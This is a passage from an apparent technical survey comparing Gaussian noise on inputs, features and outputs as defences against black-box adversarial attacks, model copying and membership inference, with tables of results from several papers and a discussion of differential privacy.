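Tao (2025), in *A Slice or the Whole Pie?*, uses Gaussian noise on the logits to make a model worse on purpose, so that a company can sell access to one model at several levels of quality. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy fell gradually as the noise increased. The method's results on image segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel, were less gradual. Tao measured quality by comparing the predicted and true regions for each class. The score is the area where the two regions overlap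 divided by the area that they cover together, averaged over the classes, so a perfect result is 1. The photographs came from PASCAL VOC, a collection with 20 kinds of object:

| Noise on the logits | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation score | 0.754 | 0.747 | 0.737 | 0.363 | 0.150 | 0.093 |

Noise of 0.8 barely lowered the score, but noise of 1.0 halved it. The formula for overtaking may explain part of the drop. When the noise rises from 0.8 to 1.0, the chance that a given rival makes up a gap of 5 logits increases about fortyfold, from 0.0005% to 0.02%. A photograph contains many background pixels, and each one that the noise switches to a rare object's label lowers that object's score. The drop is still steeper than expected from this effect, so other features of the network or the test may have contributed.

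Noise of 1 on the logits lowered the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 classifier that Dashtbani and colleagues tested by less than half a percentage point. The same noise ruined the segmentation network, so an operator cannot safely copy a noise level from one model to another. Tao fits a curve to measurements like these to find the noise level that produces a chosen quality. A defender could measure the same curve on their own data and keep the noise well below the level where quality drops.

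## Output noise and input noise tested against the same attacks

Two papers published in 2026 compared output noise directly with input noise. Output noise mostly stopped more attacks on CIFAR-10, where it also usually reduced accuracy less, but mostly stopped fewer on ImageNet. Two earlier comparisons favoured output noise on ImageNet as well, but one tested it against a different kind of input defence and the other used figures from another group's experiments.

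### Early results in favour of output noise

In 2021 Aithal and Li ran targeted NES attacks on ImageNet under several defences. The attacks succeeded on every image when the service had no defence, on 66.5% when it compressed each image as a JPEG, on 45.9% when it randomised the input, and on none when it added noise to the probabilities.

However, the input defence in this test was the early one that resizes each image at random and pads it with zeros. It does not add Gaussian noise, so the test does not show where Gaussian noise works best. The 0% result was also for output noise of 0.1, whereas Aithal and Li argue that 0.01 is enough. At 0.01, NES succeeded on 2% of images.

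Even noise of 0.1 did not reduce accuracy in this test, because the original label was restored afterwards. A service can do this with little extra computation when it uses output noise, since it already has the clean scores. With input noise, it would have to run the network a second time on the clean image.

In 2022 Aithal and Li compared Gaussian input noise with Boundary Defense, which adds noise only to low-confidence outputs. Both reduced ImageNet accuracy by almost the same amount, 1.9 points for input noise and 2.0 for Boundary Defense with a threshold of 0.4. Square Attack succeeded on 51.9% of images against input noise and on 30% against Boundary Defense. For SimBA, the rates were 38.8% and 0%.

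The two defences did not face the same test, which weakens this evidence for output noise. Aithal and Li took most of the figures for rival defences from Qin and colleagues instead of running the attacks again. They tested their own defence on 100 images and set each attack's distortion limit at a multiple of the distortion it needed without a defence. The result also depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.3, the value they recommend for ImageNet, SimBA succeeded on 96% of images, far more than against input noise.

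### Four networks and 10,000 queries

Dashtbani and colleagues ran the same attack programs, with the same settings, against noise in all three places. They attacked three CIFAR-10 networks and one ImageNet network, using 1,000 images from each dataset. The attacks were untargeted and could make up to 10,000 queries and change each pixel value by up to 0.05. One of the five attacks, ZO-signSGD, is closely related to NES.

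The output noise had a standard deviation of 1 on each logit. For input noise they used 0.01 and 0.02, and for feature noise they chose a separate level for each network. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded on between 79% and 100% of images. The table gives the accuracy lost on ordinary images, in percentage points, and the attack success rates (%):

| Network | Noise | Accuracy lost | NES | Bandit | Square | SignHunter | ZO-signSGD |
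|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | | | |
| ResNet-18 | Input, 0.01 | 0.8 | 96 | 47 | 90 | 74 | 88 |
| | Input, 0.02 | 3.4 | 88 | 55 | 79 | 60 | 76 |
| | Output | 0.4 | 87 | 51 | 66 | 43 | 80 |
| | Feature | 0.6 | 85 | 57 | 71 | 45 | 77 |
| VGG-16 | Input, 0.01 | 0.1 | 98 | 28 | 69 | 85 | 76 |
| | Input, 0.02 | 0.5 | 89 | 32 | 55 | 66 | 69 |
| | Output | 0.4 | 80 | 25 | 95 | 44 | 64 |
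| | Feature | 3.0 | 75 | 41 | 54 | 52 | 56 |
| Wide ResNet | Input, 0.01 | 1.1 | 100 | 50 | 82 | 66 | 96 |
| | Input, 0.02 | 4.0 | 78 | 59 | 76 | 57 | 89 |
| | Output | 0.3 | 92 | 53 | 69 | 40 | 85 |
| | Feature | 0.7 | 95 | 46 | 72 | 43 | 89 |
| **ImageNet** | | | | | | | |
| ResNet-50 | Input, 0.01 | 0.9 | 97 | 53 | 86 | 64 | 77 |
| | Input, 0.02 | 2.1 | 84 | 53 | 75 | 52 | 68 |
| | Output | 2.2 | 78 | 82 | 88 | 76 | 71 |
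| | Feature | 0.2 | 80 | 68 | 78 | 58 | 68 |

On each CIFAR-10 network, output noise defended better than each level of input noise against four of the five attacks, but the exception varied. On ResNet-18, for example, it did worse than input noise of 0.01 against Bandit and worse than input noise of 0.02 against ZO-signSGD. VGG-16 was the only network on which it beat both levels on the same four attacks. The largest differences were for SignHunter, where output noise was ahead by 17 to 41 points. On ResNet-18 and Wide ResNet, output noise also reduced accuracy less than either level of input noise. Raising the input noise to 0.02 lowered these two networks' accuracy by 3 to 4 points, and Square Attack and SignHunter still succeeded more often than they did against output noise.

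The worst result for output noise on CIFAR-10 looks like a faulty run. Square Attack succeeded on 95% of images for VGG-16, compared with 69% and 55% under input noise. When Dashtbani and colleagues doubled the limit on how much each pixel value could change, to 0.1, the success rate rose to nearly 100% against input noise but fell to 88% against output noise. It should not have fallen, because the looser limit still allows every image that the tighter one does. When they limited the Euclidean length of the change instead, Square Attack succeeded less often against output noise (18%) than against input noise (20% and 29%).

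On ImageNet, output noise and input noise of 0.02 reduced accuracy by almost the same amount, so they are the fairest comparison in the table. Output noise did better only against NES. It did much worse against Bandit (82% compared with 53%) and SignHunter (76% compared with 52%). Input noise of 0.01 also did better than output noise against Bandit, Square Attack and SignHunter, even though it reduced accuracy by less than half as much.

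Feature noise performed about as well as output noise on ResNet-18 and Wide ResNet. On ImageNet, it did better than output noise against four of the five attacks, with a loss of only 0.2 points. But it was much weaker there when attacks were limited by the Euclidean length of the change. Square Attack then succeeded on 68% of images, compared with 39% under output noise and about 30% under input noise.

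Other kinds of limit also make the ImageNet ranking less clear:

- With a Euclidean limit, ZO-signSGD succeeded on 84% of images against output noise and on 91% and 96% against input noise. Bandit and Square Attack still did better against output noise.
- With a limit of 0.1 per pixel value, SignHunter succeeded on 80% against output noise and on 84% and 88% against input noise. This reverses the order in the table.
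- BruSLeAttack changes only a few pixels, but by any amount. When it could change 100 pixels, it succeeded on 83% of images against output noise and on 71% against input noise of 0.02.

### A vision transformer and 1,000 queries

Javeri and colleagues ran a second set of tests, with a budget of 1,000 queries. They used output noise of 1 on the logits again but only the weaker input noise of 0.01. Besides two of the same network designs, they attacked ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. "Pixel" in the table means a limit on the change to each pixel value, and "Euclidean" a limit on the length of the whole change:

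| Network | Attack | Input noise | Output noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-18, CIFAR-10** | *Accuracy lost (points)* | *1.0* | *0.6* |
| | Bandit, pixel | 41% | 48% |
| | Bandit, Euclidean | 12% | 13% |
| | Square, pixel | 81% | 64% |
| | Square, Euclidean | 25% | 21% |
| | SignHunter, pixel | 66% | 39% |
| | BruSLeAttack | 83% | 69% |
| **ResNet-50, ImageNet** | *Accuracy lost (points)* | *0.2* | *1.7* |
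| | Bandit, pixel | 46% | 76% |
| | Square, pixel | 83% | 84% |
| **ViT-B/16, ImageNet** | *Accuracy lost (points)* | *0.2* | *1.8* |
| | Bandit, pixel | 25% | 69% |
| | Bandit, Euclidean | 8% | 47% |
| | Square, Euclidean | 22% | 59% |
| | SignHunter, pixel | 38% | 81% |

On CIFAR-10, output noise did better than input noise against Square Attack, SignHunter and BruSLeAttack, and slightly worse against Bandit. On ImageNet, output noise had no advantage. On the transformer, it reduced accuracy nine times as much as input noise did, and all four attacks in the table succeeded more than twice as often as they did against input noise. Under the per-pixel limit, Bandit succeeded on 76% of images with no defence, and output noise barely reduced that rate.

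The wide gap on the transformer seems to come mainly from input noise working better there than on ResNet-50. Under the per-pixel limit, Bandit's success rate against input noise fell from 46% on ResNet-50 to 25% on the transformer, while its success rate against output noise fell only from 76% to 69%. Nguyen and colleagues, a separate group, had also found input noise more effective on transformers than on ResNet-50 or VGG19.

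The smaller query budget probably made little difference to the ranking. Dashtbani and colleagues report success rates at several budgets, apparently for Square Attack on ResNet-18. The rate against output noise was 62% after 1,000 queries and 67% after 10,000, compared with 76% and 86% against input noise of 0.01.

### Why the ranking differs between datasets

Neither 2026 paper tests why output noise does worse on ImageNet, so any explanation is partly conjecture.

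The number of classes explains the accuracy figures well. Output noise of 1 lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 0.4 points on the three CIFAR-10 networks and by 2.2 points on the ImageNet network. A larger drop is expected on ImageNet because noise can raise any of 999 other classes above the top one, compared with 9 on CIFAR-10. The effect of input noise does not depend directly on the number of classes in this way. Input noise of 0.02 lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet by less than it lowered the accuracy of two of the three CIFAR-10 networks.

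The steepness of the model could in principle explain the success rates. In the first-order argument for input noise, the slope of the margin cancels for input noise but not for output noise. The two defences then mislead the attacker equally often when the slope of the logit margin is

$$\|g\| = \frac{\sqrt2\,\sigma}{\nu}$$

where $\sigma$ is the output noise and $\nu$ the input noise. For output noise of 1, this is 141 logits per unit of Euclidean distance when the input noise is 0.01, and 71 when it is 0.02. On a steeper model, output noise misleads the attacker less often than input noise does. ImageNet networks would therefore have to be steeper than CIFAR-10 networks.

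The available measurements weakly suggest the opposite. At the slope given by the formula, both kinds of noise also change a user's margin by the same typical amount, so comparing how much each changes the scores gives a rough indication of steepness. On ImageNet, Javeri and colleagues found that the total change in the probabilities averaged 0.11 for input noise of 0.01 and 0.26 for output noise. On CIFAR-10, Dashtbani and colleagues found that input noise changed the scores more than output noise did. If steepness alone decided the ranking, output noise would do better relative to input noise on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. But these measurements come from ordinary images and cover all the probabilities, not just the margin. The slope may also increase during an attack.

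Step size is a partial explanation. In the first-order argument, it cannot change the ranking of the two defences, because doubling the attacker's step doubles the signal under both. But the first-order approximation fails for long steps, and the ImageNet results differ by type of attack. Output noise worked well against NES and ZO-signSGD, which probe many random directions, and poorly against Square Attack and SignHunter, which move pixel values across much of the permitted range. Perhaps a single step of Square Attack or SignHunter often shifts an ImageNet margin by several logits, which is too much for noise of 1 to hide.

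If so, even longer steps should have made output noise look worse. Doubling the per-pixel limit normally doubles SignHunter's steps, but on ImageNet it raised the attack's success rate against output noise only from 76% to 80%. Against input noise of 0.02, the success rate rose from 52% to 84%.

### Chance errors that count as successes

A success rate that hardly depends on how far the attacker may change the image suggests that some of the recorded successes may be wrong labels that the noise produced by chance. The accuracy losses show that both papers took labels from the noisy scores. Neither paper describes checking whether the classifier also mislabels the attacker's final image without noise.

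Even rare errors matter over a long attack. Suppose the top class leads its only close rival by 5.3 logits, so that the classifier is 99.5% confident. With output noise of 1, the rival scores higher in about one answer in 10,000. An attack program that sends 10,000 queries and stops at the first wrong label would record a success 63% of the time, even if it made no progress. With 999 equally strong rivals, the top class would need a lead of more than 7 logits to keep errors that rare. This could explain why output noise does so much worse on ImageNet.

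Input noise can also cause chance errors, and Bandit's results suggest that it did. On all three CIFAR-10 networks, Bandit succeeded more often when the input noise was stronger. On Wide ResNet, for example, its success rate rose from 50% at noise of 0.01 to 59% at 0.02. Stronger noise should make the attacker's measurements worse, so the success rate most likely rose because the noise also produced more wrong labels.

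If chance errors count as successful attacks, the tests favour defences that never change the label. Each of the two 2026 papers proposes such a defence, Random Logit Scaling in one and Gradient Confusion in the other. Output noise can also preserve the label if the original label is restored after the noise is added, as Aithal and Li did in 2021, but neither 2026 paper tests this version. It would also help to send each original image 10,000 times unchanged, as a control, and count how many images receive a wrong label at least once.

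### Other weaknesses of the comparison

The two papers are not independent, because AmirMahdi Sadeghzadeh of Sharif University of Technology is an author of both. Each paper promotes a rival defence to noise, wherever the noise is added, so the researchers had no obvious reason to prefer input noise to output noise, but little incentive to find the best version of either. Dashtbani and colleagues put more effort into feature noise, searching for the level that gave each network the most protection against most of the attacks, whereas they used the same level of output noise throughout.

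Both 2026 papers cite Boundary Defense as the source of their output-noise baseline, but they appear to have tested a different defence. They describe adding noise of 1 to the logits, not 0.1 to the probabilities, and do not mention a confidence threshold. The measurements of Dashtbani and colleagues suggest that there was none. Over 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the smallest change that output noise made to the scores was 0.0000075. A threshold would have left confident answers unchanged, so the smallest change would have been zero.

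The 2026 results therefore apply to plain noise on every answer and do not refute the claims for Boundary Defense. A threshold could avoid some of the 2-point loss on ImageNet, but it would also give the attacker exact scores while the classifier remained confident, so its effect on the success rates is hard to predict.

The two kinds of noise were also tested at levels that reduce accuracy by different amounts, except for one ImageNet pair with losses of 2.1 and 2.2 points. On the transformer, output noise reduced accuracy more and protected less than input noise, so matching the accuracy losses would probably not make it the better defence. Reducing output noise until it lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points would cause fewer chance errors, but it would also make the attacker's comparisons more reliable. On CIFAR-10, output noise usually reduced accuracy less and protected more than input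 noise, so unequal accuracy losses cannot explain its advantage there. A full comparison would vary the level of both kinds of noise and plot the attack success rate against the accuracy lost.

Neither paper reports tuning the standard attacks to each defence. Qin and colleagues found that Square Attack, with the best settings for the attacker, succeeded on 90% of ImageNet images against input noise of 0.02. Dashtbani and colleagues found a rate of only 75%, although they took their 1,000 ImageNet images from the same study and used the same noise level, per-pixel limit and query budget. The advantage of input noise over output noise against Square Attack (75% compared with 88%) could therefore disappear if the attack were tuned. Tuning might also raise the rate against output noise, but that rate has less room to rise.

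The same test can give quite different results when it is repeated. In their averaging experiment, Dashtbani and colleagues ran Square Attack on ResNet-18 with one answer per step and 1,000 steps. It succeeded on about 57% of images against both output noise and input noise of 0.01. In their test of different budgets, the rates after 1,000 queries were 62% against output noise and 76% against input noise, and Javeri and colleagues found 64% and 81%. Each test used 1,000 images or more, so the choice of images should shift a rate by only about 3 points, and the tests must have differed in some other way. Gaps of a few points in these tables therefore mean little. Bandit's lead against output noise on ImageNet is harder to dismiss, because it was 29 and 30 points in two separate tests on ResNet-50 and 44 points on the transformer.

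## Output noise against model copying and membership inference

The attackers in the earlier tests tried to change one input until the service mislabelled it. Attackers can also use the returned scores in two other ways. In model extraction, or distillation, they train a copy of the model on the scores. In membership inference, they try to find out whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in the training data. Random noise is a weak defence against copying but a better one against membership inference, because that attacker needs an accurate answer about one specific record.

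### Why training a copy averages out the noise

An attacker can copy a model by sending the service many inputs, recording the scores and training another network to reproduce them. This can cost far less than building the original model did. The attacker can also use the copy's weights to prepare a transfer attack on the original.

Training usually minimises the cross-entropy between the returned probabilities $\tilde y$ and the copy's probabilities $f(x)$:

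$$\ell = -\sum_k \tilde y_k \log f_k(x)$$

This loss is linear in $\tilde y$, so adding zero-mean noise to the true probabilities changes the gradient from each answer but not the average gradient. Over many answers the changes largely cancel, and the copy moves towards the true probabilities. The copier doesn't need to repeat any query, because he fits one set of weights to all the answers and the noise on different images is independent. Using the same noise every time an image is queried therefore doesn't help the defender here.

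If an attacker copies a model by fitting each score as a linear function of $d$ known features, using $n$ answers with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise leaves a typical error of $\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$ in the copy's scores. With 512 features, 50,000 answers and noise of 0.1, that error is about 0.01, a tenth of the original noise. A deep network can memorise some of the noise, so it averages out less of it.

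Gaussian noise on the logits biases the average returned probabilities because the softmax is nonlinear. But the class with the highest noise-free logit still has the highest average probability, so a copy trained on these outputs can learn the original model's labels, with somewhat distorted confidence.

A service that returns only labels can change some of them at random. Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, using networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network. Without a defence, they needed only 100 queries to build a copy with 91.2% accuracy on one dataset, compared with 96.0% for the original. When the service changed 10% of its labels, their attack still outperformed the rival attacks, and they conclude that it is hard to defend against even if the service accepts lower accuracy.

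### Errors that add up

A defender can do more damage by choosing errors that do not cancel. In prediction poisoning, which Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz proposed in 2020, the service changes the probabilities so that the copier's gradient points as far as possible from its true direction. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, developed a faster method called gradient redirection, which pushes the copy's weights in a direction $z$ that the defender chooses:

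$$\max_{\tilde y}\ \langle G^{\top}\tilde y,\ z\rangle \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_k|\tilde y_k-y_k|\le\epsilon$$

The new probabilities must also be non-negative and add up to 1. Row $k$ of $G$ is the gradient of $\log f_k(x)$ with respect to the copy's weights, so the $k$-th entry of $Gz$ measures how far probability on class $k$ pushes the copy along $z$. The best solution moves up to $\epsilon/2$ of probability to the class with the highest entry from the classes with the lowest. For the cat photograph, suppose ship has the highest entry, cat has the lowest, and $\epsilon$ is 0.5. The service moves 0.25 from cat to ship and returns 0.455 for cat, 0.259 for dog and 0.285 for ship, so the label is still cat.

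Mazeika and colleagues set $z$ to a vector of ones for every query so that the pushes add up. In their tests this worked much better than opposing each answer's own gradient, perhaps because those pushes cancel out between images.

They compared both methods with a random defence, which blends each answer with complete certainty in a randomly chosen wrong class. This is not Gaussian noise and its mean is not zero, but the errors are not aimed at the copy. The table gives the copy's accuracy after each defence had cost the service 1 or 5 percentage points of its own accuracy. CUB200 is a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, and the copier's images came from classes that matched the task:

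| Classifier | Queries | Cost to service | No defence | Random | Prediction poisoning | Gradient redirection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 183,763 | 1 | 91.0% | 90.2% | 87.4% | 83.6% |
| | | 5 | 91.0% | 89.4% | 77.4% | 76.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 161,653 | 1 | 64.5% | 61.5% | 57.0% | 56.6% |
| | | 5 | 64.5% | 60.2% | 50.8% | 47.0% |
| CUB200 | 30,000 | 1 | 59.7% | 51.5% | 50.4% | 45.9% |
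| | | 5 | 59.7% | 44.0% | 44.0% | 39.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the random defence reduced the service's accuracy by 5 points, from 94.0% to 89.0%, but reduced the copy's by only 1.6 points, to 89.4%. The copy was therefore slightly more accurate than the service it was trained on, as one would expect if training averages out the errors.

The random defence did much better on CUB200, where it matched prediction poisoning at a loss of 5 points. When the copier's images came from unrelated classes, it also almost matched gradient redirection (the copy reached 34.9% accuracy, compared with 34.8% under gradient redirection). One likely reason is that the copier had only 150 answers per class to average on CUB200, compared with about 18,000 on CIFAR-10. Random errors can therefore hinder a copier with few queries.

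In gradient redirection, the defender cannot see the copied model, so he calculates the gradients on a surrogate network. Mazeika and colleagues train this surrogate on the copier's own queries and assume that the copier sends them all before starting to train, which favours the defender. A real service would have to work out which queries came from a copier. The calculation takes about 0.42 seconds per query on CUB200, compared with 2.66 seconds for prediction poisoning.

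### Noise on representations

Some services return representations, long lists of numbers that customers use as input to their own models. In *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*, Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022) added Gaussian noise to these representations. They report that the noise lowered the performance of a stolen encoder (the network that produces the representations) by up to 10%, and performance for honest users by 1% to 2%. The attacker in this test did not adapt to the defence.

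The larger figure comes from noise with a mean of 10, which adds a constant offset to every number. The copier made 9,000 queries, and the table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for models built on the stolen encoder and on the service's own answers:

| Standard deviation | Honest user, mean 10 | Copier, mean 10 | Honest user, mean 0 | Copier, mean 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 67.1% | 66.3% | 66.7% | 66.3% |
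| 1 | 65.7% | 56.9% | 63.9% | 64.8% |
| 2 | 67.9% | 56.8% | 67.2% | 66.5% |
| 3 | 64.0% | 56.9% | 65.0% | 65.5% |
| 4 | 62.2% | 55.8% | 63.1% | 63.4% |

When the noise has a mean of 10, the copier loses over 9 points at the lowest noise level and hardly any more as the noise grows, so the offset causes most of the loss. He could remove it by averaging each number over all his answers and subtracting that average. With zero-mean noise, he loses at most 2.9 points, while the honest user loses up to 3.6.

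Dziedzic and colleagues also tried replacing an answer with heavy noise when the query closely resembled an earlier one. This defence targets copiers who send two altered versions of each image, and it cut the accuracy of one model copied this way from 53.1% to 41.2%. Copiers can avoid it by sending each image once. That method gave 66.3% accuracy with the same number of queries and no defence, so copiers have little reason to send pairs.

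### A perturbation fixed for each input

An attacker can undo fresh randomness by repeating queries, so Ullah and Khojasteh's method, ADS-C, gives each input a fixed perturbation designed to make a copied model worse. The service keeps a small proxy network as a stand-in for the copy. For each class, it estimates whether training the proxy towards that class would make the proxy disagree more with the service's model on other images. It then raises the probabilities of the classes that would increase disagreement as far as it can while keeping the original label on top.

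At the strongest setting in the main tests, the accuracy of a copy trained on the returned scores fell from 81.4% to 51.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.3% to about 30% on CIFAR-100. The service's own accuracy did not change. A copy trained on the returned labels alone reached 81.6% and 47.0%, practically the same as with undefended scores, and Ullah and Khojasteh acknowledge that their defence does not affect this kind of copying. A copier could find out whether scores or labels work better by labelling a few hundred images himself.

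The service can affect this copier only by returning some wrong labels. When Ullah and Khojasteh removed the label protection for a fixed 10% of inputs, the copy trained on labels fell from 47.0% to 38.5% on CIFAR-100, and the service lost 6.4 points. They explain that the copy learned the errors instead of averaging them away because the errors were systematic. The damage thus depends on how the errors are chosen, and Gaussian noise fixed for each image would still vary randomly between images.

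### Copying a language model

Many language-model services return text without scores. The model samples each word or part of a word from its probabilities, which is equivalent to adding independent noise from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) to every logit and picking the largest result. Anyone copying such a model therefore already learns from noisy answers. Extra Gaussian noise would make the choices more random, but the copier could still average over many answers.

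Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, tested defences for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against a copier who saw only its text and used 500 queries to train a much smaller model. Perturbing the answers reduced the copy's average agreement with GPT-4.1 on five benchmarks from 44.0% to 42.6%, and lowered accuracy for honest users by 2.1%. On one financial benchmark, however, agreement rose from 28.4% to 33.7%. Dai and Dong suggest that noisy answers can give the copier a useful training signal. The test is only indirect evidence about noise on logits, because the copier had no access to them.

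### Was this record in the training data?

A network is often more confident about examples it was trained on. In the simplest membership attack, the attacker submits a record and guesses that it was in the training data if the top probability exceeds a threshold such as 0.9. To average out noise on that output, the attacker has to repeat the query or send near copies of the record, because answers about other records do not help.

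Forough and Haddadi (2025), in *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense*, propose DynaNoise, which adds more noise to confident answers. It first measures how concentrated the probabilities are, using their entropy $H(p)$:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i\log p_i, \qquad R = 1-\frac{H(p)}{\log k}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \sigma_0^2\,(1+\lambda R)$$

Here $k$ is the number of classes, $\sigma_0^2$ is the basic noise variance and $\lambda$ is a constant. $R$ is 0 when all classes are equally likely and 1 when one class has probability 1. It is 0.35 for the cat photograph and 0.99 for the confident prediction with logits of 8, 1 and 0. With $\lambda=2$, the noise variance is 1.7 times $\sigma_0^2$ for the photograph and almost 3 times $\sigma_0^2$ for the confident prediction. The service adds the noise to the logits, divides them by a temperature $T$ greater than 1, and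 applies the softmax.

This is the opposite of Boundary Defense, which adds noise only to uncertain answers, because membership shows mostly in confident ones.

Forough and Haddadi tested DynaNoise on two image datasets with ten classes each and on SST-2, a collection of sentences labelled as positive or negative. The table gives the share of correct guesses without and with the defence, where chance is 50%. In the shadow-model attack, the attacker trains his own model on similar data to learn how members and non-members differ. LiRA uses several such models and compares how likely the record's loss would be for a member and for a non-member:

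| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-10 | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 61.2% → 50.1% | 58.2% → 53.2% | 51.6% → 50.0% |
| Loss threshold | 61.8% → 52.2% | 60.0% → 59.4% | 53.4% → 50.1% |
| Shadow model | 63.9% → 50.5% | 58.2% → 55.5% | 55.7% → 50.0% |
| LiRA | 61.0% → 53.4% | 57.2% → 56.0% | 53.6% → 50.2% |
| *Model accuracy* | 78.8% → 78.1% | 79.6% → 79.6% | 86.4% → 86.1% |

The defence barely reduces accuracy, but the noise may not provide most of the protection. When Forough and Haddadi varied the settings one at a time, the temperature affected the attacks more than the amount of noise did. A higher temperature lowers every confidence value, but the attackers kept their thresholds fixed and trained their shadow models without the defence. With a temperature of 4, for example, the confident prediction's top probability falls from 0.999 to 0.76, so an attacker with a threshold of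 0.9 guesses "not a member". An attacker who knew the temperature could take the logarithm of the ratio between the top two probabilities, multiply it by 4 and recover the original logit margin, apart from the noise.

DynaNoise also assumes that identical queries are rare, since averaging the answers to a repeated query would weaken the defence. Forough and Haddadi suggest storing each noisy answer for reuse or adding more noise with each repeat.

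These results exclude attackers who use only the label, which is a serious gap. Suppose the CIFAR-10 network labels all its training images correctly. An attacker who knows a record's true label can guess "member" whenever the service labels the record correctly. At the defended accuracy of 78.1%, the attacker would be right about 61% of the time, almost as often as the confidence attack against the undefended network.

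### What differential privacy can guarantee

Differential privacy gives noise a firmer basis, because its guarantee covers every possible attack on the answers. Let $M(D)$ be the randomised answers of a service trained on dataset $D$, and let $D'$ differ from $D$ by one record. For every set of possible answers $S$, the service must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

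If $\delta$ is negligible and the record is equally likely to be in or out, no attacker can guess correctly more than $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ of the time. This worst-case limit is 73% for $\varepsilon=1$ and 52.5% for $\varepsilon=0.1$. At $\varepsilon=1$ it is higher than the success rate of any of the attacks on the undefended models, so $\varepsilon$ must be small for the limit to be useful.

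PixelDP's formula for Gaussian noise applies here too, with an extra factor for the number of answers, $k$:

$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta\sqrt{k}}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the most that one record can change an answer, and the factor $\sqrt k$ offsets what an attacker gains by averaging $k$ answers. Without a limit on the influence of one record, retraining could in principle change an answer from certainty in one class to certainty in another, so $\Delta$ is $\sqrt2$. With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, the noise on each probability then needs a standard deviation of 6.9 for a single answer and 690 for 10,000 answers, which would make the scores useless. DynaNoise uses far less noise by replacing this worst case with an estimate based on entropy, but Forough and Haddadi state that it has no formal guarantee.

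The same noise does less harm when it is added to votes. In PATE, each record is used to train only one teacher, so it can change only one vote. Noise of 6.9 votes has little effect when 250 teachers largely agree. But by this formula, 100 answers would need noise of 69 votes, so the teachers answer only a limited number of queries. Their answers train the model that serves the customers.

The other standard approach, DP-SGD, limits how much each example can affect a training step and adds Gaussian noise to the step. The privacy guarantee then covers everything computed from the finished model, including labels and any number of queries. However, the noise makes training less effective, and Forough and Haddadi note that strict guarantees often reduce accuracy significantly.
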